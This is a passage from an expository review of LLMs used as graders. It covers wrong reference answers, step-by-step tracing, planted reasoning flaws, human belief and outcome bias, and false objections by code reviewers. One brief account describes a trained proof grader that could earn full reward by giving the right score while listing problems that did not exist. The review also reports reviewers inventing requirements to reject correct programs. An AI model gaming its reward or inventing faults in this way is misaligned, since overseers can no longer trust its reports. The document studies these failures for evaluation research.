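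This result is consistent with GPT-5 doing well in the swapped-reference experiment, because GPT-5.2 was answering questions, not grading. GPT-5.2 had to work out an answer from a passage, write an explanation and choose among four options, while GPT-5 only had to compare a sentence with a short reference. Conflict hardly mattered in *Task Matters* when the task was only to copy a sentence from the passage, and comparing short answers may be closer to copying than to answering questions.

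GPT-5.2 also erred in both directions. When told to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge, it still relied on the passage, and its accuracy fell from 89.2% with an agreeing passage to 33.7% with a plausible conflicting one. If that weakness carried over to grading, GPT-5.2 would follow wrong references too readily, the opposite of GPT-4o's error.

Sun, Bai and Dredze tested only one grader, GPT-4o, on 50 examples. It agreed with human graders at 0.79, while the humans agreed with each other at 0.90. In one disagreement, the question was whether you can treat a toothache at home, and the reference was "Yes". The response said that you usually can, then repeated advice from its passage to put motor oil on the tooth. GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous. That broke its instructions, but most people would want to know about the dangerous advice.

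### When the reference is wrong

A grader should follow a reference answer only if the reference is correct. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) includes a prompt that tells the grader to begin by comparing the response with a reference answer. GPT-4 wrote the references for that benchmark's mathematics and reasoning questions, and Krumdick and colleagues found 15 of the 40 faulty. Some had a wrong answer, and others reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. Invalid reasoning in a reference is easy to miss when only final answers are graded, but a grader assessing reasoning would be comparing a response's sound reasoning with the reference's invalid reasoning.

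Krumdick and colleagues edited good references to include a mistake that changed the final answer. Across the five graders, on questions GPT-4o could answer, agreement with people was 0.69 with expert references, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with the wrong ones. The wrong references did worse than none mainly because graders rejected correct responses that did not match them. References that GPT-4o had written and people had checked did nearly as well as the experts' (0.61), so people's time may be better spent checking references than writing them.

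Some graders noticed that a reference was wrong and passed the correct response anyway. Krumdick and colleagues count this as a success because they compare verdicts with the truth, whereas Lee and colleagues would count it as a failure because they compare verdicts with the reference. Both standards are reasonable, since a grader may be right to reject a careless reference or confidently wrong to reject a careful one. A verdict of "correct" alone doesn't show which standard the grader used.

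The verdict can also hide a second reading of the question. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) gives the example of the question "The cat in the hat boy and girl?" The reference answer was written for someone asking who played the girl in the 2003 film. The response said that the boy and girl have no names in the story, and made clear that it was answering a question about their names. The model grader ignored the reference and passed the response. The researchers counted this as the grader's only error in 30 answers, though they found the response hard to fault.

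### Asking two questions instead of one

A grader could report whether the response matches the reference and, separately, whether the grader doubts the reference. In the *Jungle Book* case, GPT-4o could then have reported that the answer matched and that the reference was wrong. The grader would still have to judge whether the stated reasons support the answer. The table shows how the three judgements would work if the reference for the staff-table question were 9.

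| Response | Matches the reference? | Doubts the reference? | Do the reasons support the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: calendar year, 14 | No | Yes: 14 is also acceptable | Yes |
| B: calendar year, 13 | No | Yes: 14 is also acceptable | No |
| C: calendar year, 9 | Yes | Yes: 14 is also acceptable | No |

"Doubts the reference" should distinguish at least two cases, because a reference can be wrong or can be one of several good answers. In *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction* (2026), for example, when a model's correction differed from the reference, two model graders chose whether to prefer the reference, prefer the model's version or rate both equally valid. People decided when the graders disagreed. *Judging the Judges* (2024) let human graders answer "maybe correct" or "maybe incorrect" when they lacked the knowledge to decide, so that the researchers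 could review those cases.

A doubt about the reference answer usually applies to every response to the same question. The grader can therefore examine the reference once, using the task and its source material, before it sees any response. This prevents a persuasive response from creating the doubt. The evaluator should still let the grader reconsider the reference if a response makes a new argument. A person can then check the references that the grader doubts.

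The grader should have to give evidence when it doubts a reference answer, because it would raise too many doubts if disagreement were enough. GPT-5's answer differed from the reference on 351 of the 1,000 NQ-Open questions and 100 of the 1,000 SciQ questions, and many of those differences probably come from vague questions or alternative wording. A grader can also miss a bad reference when it doesn't know the subject, so the lack of a doubt is weak evidence that the reference is right.

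None of these studies tested the two outputs together, but Lee and colleagues' items would make a good test. The first output should follow the reference in all four pairings. The second should flag the swapped references but not most of the original ones. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law exams, uses controls that would help test the first output. For each case, its graders also score the reference solution, the reference solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. A grader that follows the reference should score the first high and the other two low.

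## Checking the steps apart from the final answer

A grader can use a correct reference answer to check a response's conclusion, but not whether the steps leading to it were sound. The grader can either solve the task and compare answers, or trace the response's steps and check each one. Solving the task makes the grader's own answer the standard and reveals little about the response's reasoning. Tracing the steps replaces one large question with several small ones, such as how many start dates in a staff table fall in 2025.

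Right answers sometimes rest on bad reasoning. Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *OPV*, trained a model to find the first wrong step in a solution, then ran it on a widely used collection of AI-written solutions whose makers had checked only the final answers. They estimated that about 7% of the solutions reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, close to what experts found. A grader that solved the problems and compared answers would pass all of these flawed solutions.

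### A procedure for tracing

1. List the premises: the facts that the task supplies and the reading that the response uses, which has to be one of the accepted readings.
2. Take the steps in order and ask what each one rests on. It may rest on a premise, an earlier step, a calculation or an established fact. If it rests on something the response never stated, write down what is missing.
3. Judge later steps on the response's own earlier results, so that a follow-on error does not count as a new mistake.
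4. Ask whether the answer follows from the premises and the steps.

All four responses to the staff-table question have the same facts available, and A, B and C all state the calendar-year reading.

| Response | What the answer rests on | Does it follow? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: calendar year, 14 | A count of the 2025 start dates, and a recount gives 14 | Yes | Supported |
| B: calendar year, 13 | A count of the 2025 start dates, but a recount gives 14 | From the miscount, but not from the table | One error, in the count |
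| C: calendar year, 9 | Nothing in the 2025 rows gives 9 | No | Not supported |
| D: 14, no reasons | No stated steps | Nothing to trace | No credit for support, and no error found |

A grader who would have answered 9 can reach all four results without using its own answer. C is the hardest for this grader, because 9 would be correct if "last year" meant the past twelve months. The second step requires the grader to write down that reading as something C left out, and that reading plainly contradicts the one C stated.

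Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, tested Theoria, an automated system that works this way. One model rewrites an answer as a chain of steps, each of which must rest on a citation, a computation or something given in the problem. Other models judge the steps. If they reject one, Theoria can sometimes still justify it by recording an extra premise, which should be a standard convention in the field. The system then certifies the chain or declines to.

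On 100 graduate-level science questions, attempted three times each, the best configuration certified 105 of 300 answers. Of those, 92 (87.6%) matched the official answer, compared with 56.3% of the solver's first answers. The system certified 54 answers without adding a premise, and 52 of them were right. It certified the other 51 only with an added premise, which it recorded, and 40 of those were right. The two groups contain different questions, so the difference in accuracy can't be attributed to the added premises, but needing one looks like a useful warning sign that an answer may be wrong.

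With tracing, Theoria generated about 45,000 tokens (word fragments) per problem, compared with about 5,300 for solving a problem once. Taking a vote among eight sampled answers used about as many output tokens as Theoria and got 82.9% right on the questions it answered, too close to Theoria's figure to tell which was more accurate. A vote gives no information about the reasons behind an answer, so this comparison matters only to someone who wants right answers.

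A refusal to certify was also hard to interpret. In a diagnostic run with a weaker configuration, Theoria completed 88 problems, and in 52 of them the rewriting model never produced a valid chain for the judges to read. An evaluator who counted those refusals as bad reasoning would penalize answers for a failure of the grading system.

Another model, given the chains but not the official answers, rejected 34 of the 105 certified chains. Of those 34, 25 had the right final answer. The model classified 20 of the rejected chains as having gaps and 14 as having errors. No human checked its verdicts, and some of the gaps may have appeared only because it was given a shortened version of each chain.

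### Right answers with planted flaws

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, built a test that a grader cannot pass by solving the problem. They started with correct worked solutions to mathematics problems, from grade-school exercises to competition questions, and damaged the reasoning but kept a valid final answer. They checked all 1,001 results by hand.

| Planted flaw | What the researchers changed | Solutions |
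|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | They removed a fact from the question, so nobody could solve it, and left the solution using that fact | 258 |
| Shuffled reasoning | They put the steps in a random order | 259 |
| Missing reasoning | They deleted an essential step | 228 |
| Circular reasoning | They had a model write a solution that asserts the answer in impressive language without deriving it | 256 |

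Graders gave each solution a score from 0 to 3, where 3 meant no flaws in the reasoning. They had a rubric and six graded examples. The researchers counted any score below 3 as catching the flaw, so a grader got credit even if it marked the solution down for the wrong reason.

The three comparison tasks had 861 items each. Models solved the original problems in the first, graded sound solutions with right answers in the second, and graded flawed solutions with wrong answers in the third. The researchers tested nine models and gave 195 American adults a smaller set of the same tasks.

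| Task | Nine models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | At least 94.7% | 80.8% |
| Pass a sound solution with a right answer | At least 90.5% | 83.1% |
| Catch a flawed solution with a wrong answer | At least 97.4% | 80.3% |
| Catch a flawed solution with a right answer | 25.2% to 83.4% | 74.5% |

The models did very well when the answer and the reasoning were both good or both bad. When only the reasoning was bad, OpenAI's o1 caught 25.2% of the flawed solutions, GPT-5 caught 51.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 78.9%, and Claude Fable 5, the best of the nine, caught 83.4%. The models caught most of the circular solutions, but many struggled with shuffled steps, and all did poorly on missing ones. They wrote more when grading these solutions than when solving the problems, so lack of effort does not explain the results.

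Newer models clearly do better than o1, but Claude Fable 5 still gave full marks to one in six flawed solutions to problems it could almost always solve.

The human figures are not directly comparable with the models' because people had easier material. Each person solved three problems and graded nine solutions, all based on grade-school problems. People were also harsher overall, marking down 16.9% of the sound solutions, while no model marked down more than 9.5%. A grader that rejects more of everything will catch more flaws, so a fairer measure is the difference between how often a grader marks down flawed solutions and how often it marks down sound ones. By that measure, people (about 58 points) did better than GPT-5 (between 42 and 48) but worse than the strongest model, Claude Fable 5 (at least 74).

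### Whether the answer causes the mistake

Sun and colleagues think that grading models work out the right answer, find it in the solution and then judge the steps leniently. They looked for signs of this in the graders' reasoning, or in a summary of it where the company hides the full text. Claude Haiku 5.5 sorted these texts by whether the grader had solved the problem first or traced the student's steps. The researchers also labelled 100 of the texts by hand, 38 as solving first and 62 as tracing the steps, and agreed with Haiku on 73. Solving first was common when the models graded flawed solutions. But Haiku's instructions defined it partly as glossing over the student's steps, so some of the link between solving first and missing the flaw is true by definition.

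Tracing a solution step by step did not guarantee correct grading either. In one problem, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The student's solution is circular and justifies 20 trucks as "axiomatically mandated", using invented principles. GPT-6 Astra went through it step by step, credited the student with the equation *t* + 2*t* = 60, which the student had not written, and gave full marks. This example is weaker evidence of a grading failure than the researchers suggest, because the solution does mention that 20 and its double make 60, which confirms the answer but does not derive it.

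The stronger evidence comes from an experiment on four open models, whose internal workings researchers can alter. As a model reads, each layer of its network represents each piece of text as a set of numbers called activations. The researchers started with flawed solutions that a model had wrongly passed. They raised each whole-number answer by one, so that 9 became 10, and left the reasoning unchanged. They ran the model on this version and saved its activations at the answer. Then they ran it on the original solution and replaced its activations at the answer with the saved ones. The text still had the right answer, but the model processed it as if the answer were wrong.

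The table gives the share of verdicts that changed from "correct" to "incorrect".

| Model | Wrong answer in the text | Activations replaced in all layers | Activations replaced in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 69.8% | 55.6% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 80.5% | 80.5% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50.5% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.3% | 85.6% | 44.1% |

The answer clearly affected the verdict, but the experiment does not show that a model would find the flaw if the right answer were absent. A grader that checked only the answer would also change its verdict, because the new answer is wrong. In one published example, GPT-oss-20B passed an empty argument about simplifying an expression, then rejected it because a coefficient was 22 instead of 21, and still did not comment on the argument. In another, it passed the solution again even with the wrong answer. The percentages also apply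 only to solutions that each model had already misjudged, and the closed models may behave differently.

Some evidence suggests that the models detect flaws they do not penalise. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell sound from flawed reasoning using only a model's activations. Among solutions with shuffled steps, the classifier identified 84.0% as flawed, while GPT-oss-20B's own verdicts caught 22.8%. Among solutions with missing premises, the classifier identified 66.4% and the verdicts caught 68.2%. GPT-oss-20B therefore probably detected that steps were out of order, but it may have accepted the solutions because the answer was right or because it judged that the order did not matter.

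### When a missing step counts as a flaw

Competent readers often fill in small steps, so a grader that passes a solution with a missing step may be reading it sensibly. In one test problem, Henry takes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the solver has to find how far he rode between the stops. The damaged solution says that 40 miles remained after the first stop and that he therefore rode 25 miles between the two, but it leaves out 40 − 15 = 25. DeepSeek R1 noticed the omission, assumed the student had done the subtraction, and gave full marks. Sun and colleagues count this as inventing an excuse, but many teachers would also have given full marks.

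People were close to chance on the solutions with missing steps. They may have the same bias as the models, or they may not regard these omissions as flaws. The grading instructions were unclear on this point. The rubric warned against "logical leaps", but none of the six examples showed one, though one showed shuffled steps and another an invented premise.

This objection weakens the study's result but doesn't remove it. GPT-5 gave full marks to about 484 of the 1,001 flawed solutions, and only 228 of the 1,001 have a missing step. Even if all 228 deserved to pass, GPT-5 wrongly passed at least 256 of the other 773, or a third. Someone who also thinks the order of the steps doesn't matter could, in principle, excuse nearly all of GPT-5's passes by adding the 259 shuffled solutions. But the instructions explicitly classed shuffled steps as a serious error, so a grader that passed those solutions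 wasn't following its instructions. Claude Fable 5 passed only about 166 flawed solutions, so all of them could be solutions with a missing step.

A reasonable rule is that the grader may supply a missing step if the task's facts and the response's earlier steps leave only one sensible candidate, and if the grader writes it down. Henry's subtraction qualifies, since the 15 miles are in the question and no other calculation fits. This rule would not let the grader supply the twelve-month reading that would fix response C, because C stated a different one. The rule has to be stricter for proofs, where the omitted step can be the hard part of the problem. It also has to allow for steps the task lets people skip. The model grader in the proof-based courses was too strict because it demanded steps that the students were free to leave out.

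Reasons with a gap can still support a conclusion, and a grader may want to record that separately. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) asked a legal expert to assess sets of passages from ten cases at the European Court of Human Rights. The expert decided whether each set supported the finding that a state had violated someone's rights, and whether it was sufficient to reach that finding. Another expert had chosen some of the passages, and two automatic methods had chosen the rest. One method's passages failed both tests in nine of the ten cases, and the other's in seven, mainly because they were broken fragments such as "stated that, based".

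Three older open models judged the same passages. Without examples to follow, their agreement with the expert ranged from −0.23 to 0.29 on support and from −0.03 to 0.40 on sufficiency, where 0 is chance. This is weak evidence about how well models judge reasons, because the test used one expert, 30 sets of passages, and fragments instead of written arguments. Judging reasons in other settings may take as much preparation as the experts needed here. Four of them worked through twelve pilot decisions, revising the guidelines as they went, before they settled on what it means for a passage to support a conclusion.

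### Belief bias and outcome bias in people

Long before anyone used AI models as graders, psychologists had found that people judge arguments by their conclusions. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave students short arguments and asked whether a conclusion necessarily followed. In one argument, the premises were that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive, and the conclusion was that some addictive things are not cigarettes. This doesn't follow, because cigarettes could be the only addictive things. But the conclusion is true, and most students accepted it.

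The table gives the percentage of students who accepted each kind of conclusion in the three experiments.

| Conclusion | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64) | Experiment 3 (32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows, believable | 92 | 86 | 91 |
| Follows, unbelievable | 46 | 62 | 53 |
| Does not follow, believable | 92 | 66 | 67 |
| Does not follow, unbelievable | 8 | 13 | 6 |

In the first experiment, students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not the conclusions followed from the premises. The third experiment's instructions put more stress on logical necessity, but students still accepted two-thirds of the believable conclusions that did not follow. These invalid arguments with believable conclusions are the closest match to a right answer with flawed reasoning. When a grader disagrees with a response, the relevant case is the opposite one, a valid argument with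 an unbelievable conclusion.

In some of the experiments, students thought aloud, and those who mentioned a premise before the conclusion were the least biased. They accepted 54% of the believable conclusions that did not follow, compared with 73% for students who mentioned only the conclusion and 78% for those who began with the conclusion and went on to the premises. They also rejected 30% of the valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, compared with 70% and 48% for the other two groups. The tracing procedure likewise leaves the conclusion until last. However, the students chose their own order, and only about a quarter of the records went from premises to conclusion. The more careful reasoners may simply have started with the premises.

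One explanation for the pattern is that people look at the conclusion first and check the logic only if they find the conclusion unbelievable. *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, by Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, calls this selective scrutiny. A grader who worked this way would check the reasons for answers it disagreed with and accept the rest unchecked, which would produce an agreement gap even if every fault it found was real. Evans and colleagues doubted that selective scrutiny fully explained their results. Students turned to the premises slightly more often after an unbelievable conclusion, but the difference was too small to account for what they found.

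People judge decisions by their results in much the same way. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described medical decisions to 20 students, including the odds of each result, and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking behind each one. In one case, a doctor performs a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add about five years to his life, but kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 to 3, students gave the decision an average of 0.85 if the man survived and −0.05 if he died. Across 140 pairs of cases that differed only in the result, students rated the successful one higher 44% of the time and the failed one higher 9% of the time.

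Another experiment used simple gambles, so that students couldn't suspect a doctor of knowing something they didn't. In one, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, the average rating of his decision was 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

People showed the bias even when they believed that results should not affect the rating. In the first experiment, the researchers asked eight students about this. Seven said that results should not matter, yet those seven still rated successful decisions higher. In the fourth experiment, the researchers analysed the decision ratings only of people who held this view, and found the bias again. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication of the first experiment with 692 people, also found the bias. Telling a grader to ignore the answer may therefore not be enough.

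Results are sometimes legitimate evidence about the quality of a decision. If nobody knows what a surgeon knew, a patient's death is some reason to suspect a bad decision. Baron and Hershey ruled this out by giving the students all the information the decision-maker had, and a grader who has the task and the stated reasons is in nearly the same position as those students. A wrong answer is still informative if the question has only one right answer. Valid steps from true premises cannot lead to a false conclusion, so a wrong answer means there is a mistake in the premises or the steps, and the grader should keep looking until it finds it. This does not apply when a question has several defensible answers.

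### Long and fluent reasoning

The steps can also sway a grader for reasons unrelated to whether they support the answer. Smaller model graders passed many more wrong answers once they could see the reasoning. Tu and colleagues found that, on factual questions, the small model Qwen3-8B changed from rightly rejecting an answer to wrongly accepting it in 34.0% of all cases, compared with 0.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But when the larger model DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the reasoning, every grader, including the stronger ones, passed more answers after seeing it.

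In one case, a model was asked who the girl is in the video for Green Day's song "21 Guns". Its reasoning put the song on the wrong album, then identified her as Amanda Kessel, describing Kessel as a fan with a connection to the band. The right answer is Lisa Stelly. The reasoning was consistent and easy to follow, and the weak graders believed it. Asking what evidence supported each step would have exposed the error, because the model had only its own belief to support the claim about Kessel.

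To separate the effect of fluency from that of truth, the researchers inserted four true but irrelevant sentences into the reasoning, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. GPT-4o passed 48.6% of the answers without these sentences, 39.2% with them at the end, and 18.4% with them at the beginning. DeepSeek-V3.1's pass rate fell from 24.4% to under 2% in both cases, although 44.8% of the answers were right. Making some or all of the inserted sentences false lowered the pass rate further for most graders, but increasing the number of false sentences had no consistent effect.

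These graders were judging whether the answer was correct, and an irrelevant fact about the Earth's orbit doesn't affect that or whether the other steps support the answer. The graders also gave their verdicts without reasoning first, so graders that check the steps in writing may do better. A grader judging the reasoning should ignore a sentence that no later step depends on, or mark it down under a separate criterion for clarity.

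### Models trained to score single steps

A process reward model is trained to score each step of a solution, usually so that another model can learn from the scores. It seems well suited to tracing. A common way to turn the scores into a verdict is to fail the solution if any step scores below 0.5, so a good ending cannot make up for a bad step.

Sun and colleagues tested three of these models on the flawed solutions they had collected. The best, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, caught 67.8% of the flawed solutions with right answers and 93.8% of those with wrong answers. It did better than GPT-5 on the first group despite being a very small model, but it also marked about a fifth of the sound solutions as flawed. It caught 91% of the circular solutions but only 49% of those with a missing step.

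The researchers suggest two reasons but tested neither. First, a step can be fine in itself and still not follow from the earlier steps, and a model that concentrates on the current step will miss this. Second, developers often produce the training labels by having a model continue the solution many times from a given step, then labeling the step by how often the continuations reach the right answer. A strong model can recover from a bad step, so the bad step gets a good label. The scores then partly measure whether a capable solver could still get the right answer from there, so the final answer still influences the grade.

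Wu and colleagues used human labels to avoid this problem. Another model first condenses a long chain of reasoning into a short series of steps, dropping repeated calculations and abandoned attempts. Their grader then identifies the first wrong step or reports that there is none. They trained it on more than 40,000 expert-marked solutions, chosen because earlier versions of the grader gave inconsistent verdicts on them. On a new test of 2,200 expert-marked solutions, the grader was exactly right 71.9% of the time, compared with 55.1% for a larger process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B. On an older benchmark with more elementary mistakes, the scores were closer, at 80.9% and 76.7%.

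Condensing the reasoning should prevent graders from penalising mistakes that the writer had already abandoned, which was one of the faults in ProofGrader. But the model that writes the summary could fill in a missing step or hide a contradiction before the grader sees it. A grader that stops at the first wrong step also cannot give credit for sound work after it, so this design is better for deciding whether the whole argument is correct than for awarding partial credit.

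### Hiding the final answer

If seeing the answer distorts how graders judge the steps, the obvious remedy is to hide it, but none of the experiments described here tested that. Sun and colleagues replaced the answer with a wrong one but never removed it. Tu and colleagues hid the reasoning and showed the answer. The model that audited Theoria's chains did not have the official answers, but it saw each chain's own conclusion.

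Wu and colleagues came closest to this. They tested graders with and without the official answer, and the graders could see the response's own answer both times. On their new test, having the official answer raised the share of exactly right grades from 71.9% to 78.9% for their own grader and from 56.9% to 67.0% for DeepSeek R1. On the older benchmark it made little difference to most graders, and one did much worse with it (64.7%, compared with 75.8%). So knowing the right answer can help a grader locate a mistake, presumably because a mismatch between the two answers shows that there is one to find. A grader working without any answer would lose that help.

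Hiding the response's answer may also achieve less than it seems to. A strong grader can solve the problem and find the answer itself, and the response's last step often reveals it. A circular solution may mention the answer in every paragraph. If the answer were hidden permanently, the grader would also miss that C's answer contradicts its stated reading.

It would probably be better for the grader to read the steps and write down what they establish before seeing the answer. For C, the grader would note that the calendar-year reading leads to 14, then see that the response answered 9. The planted flaws would be a good test of this method. Researchers could compare graders who see the answer from the start, never see it, or see it only after recording a judgment of the steps. They would need to include sound solutions, since hiding the answer could make graders suspicious of everything.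 They would also need to count a flaw as caught only when the grader names it.

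## Telling an error from a difference of opinion

A grader that checks a response step by step produces a list of objections. Some are to mistakes, and others are to choices the grader would have made differently. Both kinds can sound equally convincing, so the grader needs to test each objection before deducting marks for it.

### Six steps for every objection

1. Name the step that the objection is about.
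2. Quote it.
3. State the rule or fact that the step breaks, and where that rule or fact comes from.
4. Produce a counterexample, or a check that someone else could repeat.
5. Ask whether the objection still holds on the response's own reading of the task, if that is one of the accepted readings.
6. Correct the step and ask whether the reasoning still leads to the conclusion.

For response B to the staff-table question, the grader quotes the claim that 13 people joined in 2025. The table has 14 start dates in that year, and the grader lists those rows so that anyone can count them. The count is wrong on B's own calendar-year reading, and correcting it changes the answer.

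In the sixth step, the grader checks whether the reasoning leads to the answer. Checking only whether the answer is still right would again let flawed steps pass. A circular solution may state the right number, but once the grader strikes out the circular step, the remaining steps don't lead to that number.

The test sorts objections into four kinds: errors, gaps, unstated requirements and preferences.

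| Objection | Response | Result of the test | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| The table has 14 start dates in 2025, not 13 | B | A recount confirms it, and the answer changes | Error |
| The calendar-year reading does not give 9 | C | A recount gives 14, and the answer changes | Error |
| The response never shows how it got 14 | D | There is no step to quote and no false claim | Gap |
| "Last year" means the past twelve months, so the answer is 9 | A | It fails on A's own reading, which the task allows | Unstated requirement |
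| The response should have named the 14 people | A | The question asked only how many | Unstated requirement |
| The number should come before the explanation | A | No rule requires it, and the answer stays the same | Preference |

The grader deducts marks for an error, and the sixth step helps decide how many. It also deducts marks for a gap, unless the earlier rule for missing steps lets it fill the gap in. The grader should drop an unstated requirement unless it can quote where the task imposes it or name the convention that does. A preference can go into a comment but should not change a score for support.

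No study described here tested all six steps together, but several tested one or two of them.

### Objections to correct programs

Software is a good place to study false objections because running a program can settle many disputes about it. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models from 2024 and 2025 whether short Python programs did what a written description required. They used more than 700 tasks from three benchmarks, each with a correct program and a buggy one. The models could not run the code.

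One prompt required only a yes or no. A second also required an explanation, and a third required an explanation and a corrected program whenever the answer was no. The table gives the results, in percent, on HumanEval, one of the three benchmarks.

| Reviewer | False rejections, verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix | False acceptances, verdict only | With explanation and fix |
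|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 23.2 | 34.1 | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 | 86.6 | 84.1 | 17.1 | 6.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 | 31.1 | 48.8 | 6.7 | 4.9 |

Asking the models only for an explanation had mixed effects, but every model rejected more correct programs when it also had to supply a fix. For GPT-4o, the longest prompt eliminated all 4 false acceptances but raised false rejections from 43 to 120.

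The prompts in the experiment asked for the verdict first and the explanation afterwards. Models write in order, so the explanation could not have informed the verdict, and the experiment doesn't show that careful reasoning makes reviewers too harsh. More likely, the request for faults and repairs suggested to the model that there was something to repair. A grader that tests its objections should therefore do so before it gives a verdict.

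Some of the rejections may also have been reasonable. Jin and Chen acknowledge that a benchmark's correct program may follow only one of several plausible readings of the description.

They also sorted the reasons models gave for 4,190 false rejections. In 48.2% of cases, the model claimed an error in the program's logic, often without giving an input that would expose it. In 14.1%, it invented a requirement. In 13.2%, it claimed a mistake at a boundary, such as using "less than" where the program needed "less than or equal to", and in 11.7% it misread the description. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

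Most of these false objections looked like errors rather than preferences, so a grader can't sort its objections by their wording. A counterexample can help a lot. For example, a single input at the boundary would confirm or refute the claim of a boundary mistake. Jin and Chen recommend that reviewers quote the clause of the description that the program violates, give an input with its wrong output, and separate possible risks from confirmed violations.

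Some objections would have failed even earlier because they identified no faulty step. GPT-4o's explanation contradicted its verdict 61 times, and in nearly all of those cases it had rejected a program that the explanation described as correct.

One of their examples shows a mostly good objection. A program meant to count the digits of a number loops until the number equals 12 instead of 0. The reviewer quoted this condition, said what it should be, and gave the input 12345, for which the loop stops at 12 with digits still uncounted. The reviewer then claimed that the loop also stops early for 11223305. But if the loop removes one digit at a time, that number goes from 112 to 11 and never equals 12, so the loop would run forever. The verdict was still right, but running the program on the second input would have shown that the claim about it was wrong.

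Jin and Chen count this explanation as a wrong diagnosis because it describes the fault as missing logic, while the benchmark's label is a wrong value. They report that when GPT-4o correctly rejected a HumanEval solution, its explanation matched the labelled symptom 98.2% of the time but the labelled cause only 59.1%. If other mismatches are like this one, part of the gap comes from how the categories are named.

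### Running the objection

A reviewer that proposes a fix is making a claim about what the program gets wrong. Jin and Chen's filter checks that claim by running the original and fixed programs on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description.

| Original program | Reviewer's fix | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes and gives the same outputs | Accepts the original, because the fix was unnecessary |
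| Passes | Fails | Accepts the original, because the fix broke it |
| Fails | Passes | Keeps the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Uses only the benchmark's tests, lets the reviewer judge again up to twice, and keeps the rejection if nothing settles it |

Averaged over the five models, the filter cut false rejections from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on a second benchmark, and from 51.0% to 24.0% on a third. False acceptances rose by at most 2.5 points for any model.

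These figures are probably better than a real reviewer could achieve, because the filter had the benchmark's own tests, which the correct programs should pass. The remaining false rejections therefore probably came from extra tests that were too strict, or from reviews without a usable fix. If the extra tests were too strict, the model that wrote them was also adding unstated requirements.

A grader of written reasoning can do something similar by writing out the corrected step. A grader that cannot write one, or whose correction only rewords the original, should drop the objection. Nobody in these studies tried this on prose, where no program can compare the two versions.

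Code can check some objections exactly, even when they concern text. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) studied diagrams that show which claims in a short text support or attack which others. They planted structural defects, such as a claim that indirectly supports itself, and asked Gemini 3.7 Flash to review the diagrams. It found nearly all of the defects but also objected to 11 of 112 correct diagrams. For about 6% of the correct diagrams, its verdict varied across three identical requests.

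A simple program made neither mistake and took about a millisecond per diagram, while the model took nearly three seconds. Bąba and Chudziak recommend running exact checks on everything and saving model reviewers for questions that no exact check can answer. For the staff table, code should count the rows, and the grader should decide whether the calendar year is an acceptable reading.

Their study also shows why the third step of the test requires the source of a rule. A model had to name the type of each argument, and the instructions mentioned a standard list of types without including it. In 24 of the 112 diagrams, at least one name was not on the list. Neither the program nor a reviewer could have caught this, because nobody had given them the list of allowed names.

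### Checking the objection without regrading the response

A second grader can check an objection without grading the whole response again. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to grade proofs and rewarded it for matching experts' scores. But the model could earn the full reward for a flawed proof by giving it the right score, even if the problems it listed did not exist. The researchers therefore trained another model to judge whether each problem was real and whether the problems justified the score.

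With this check in the reward, the average quality of the grader's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. The same model supplied the reward and measured this quality, so the grader may partly have learned to satisfy that model. Shao and colleagues also found that reviewing an objection is easier than finding problems from scratch. People who supervise model graders may therefore be able to check an objection to a proof that they could not have graded alone.

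A checker can still impose its own answer if it grades the proof itself and then approves the grader's objections that fit that grade. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a set of tests for writing and checking proofs, includes a prompt that tells the checker to compare the grader's objections with an expert's notes instead of grading the proof again. The checker looks at whether the grader found the first fatal error and any repairable errors, and whether it raised any false objections. Objections to steps after the first fatal error do not count as false, which is sensible because those steps may depend on the error.

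Quotations make a grade easier to check, and code can do part of the checking. Nagl proposes that a model grader quote the passage that earns each credit and that a program confirm the quote appears in the answer. The same rule suits deductions. Someone still has to decide whether the passage means what the grader says, since a writer may state a rule only to reject it, and whether it justifies the change in marks. An omission leaves nothing to quote, so the grader has to give a reason, and it can also quote the steps on either side of the gap. Nagl treats a quote that doesn't exist as the grading system's mistake. The system should grade again or ask a person, and the writer should never lose marks for it.

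### Gaps that may not be gaps

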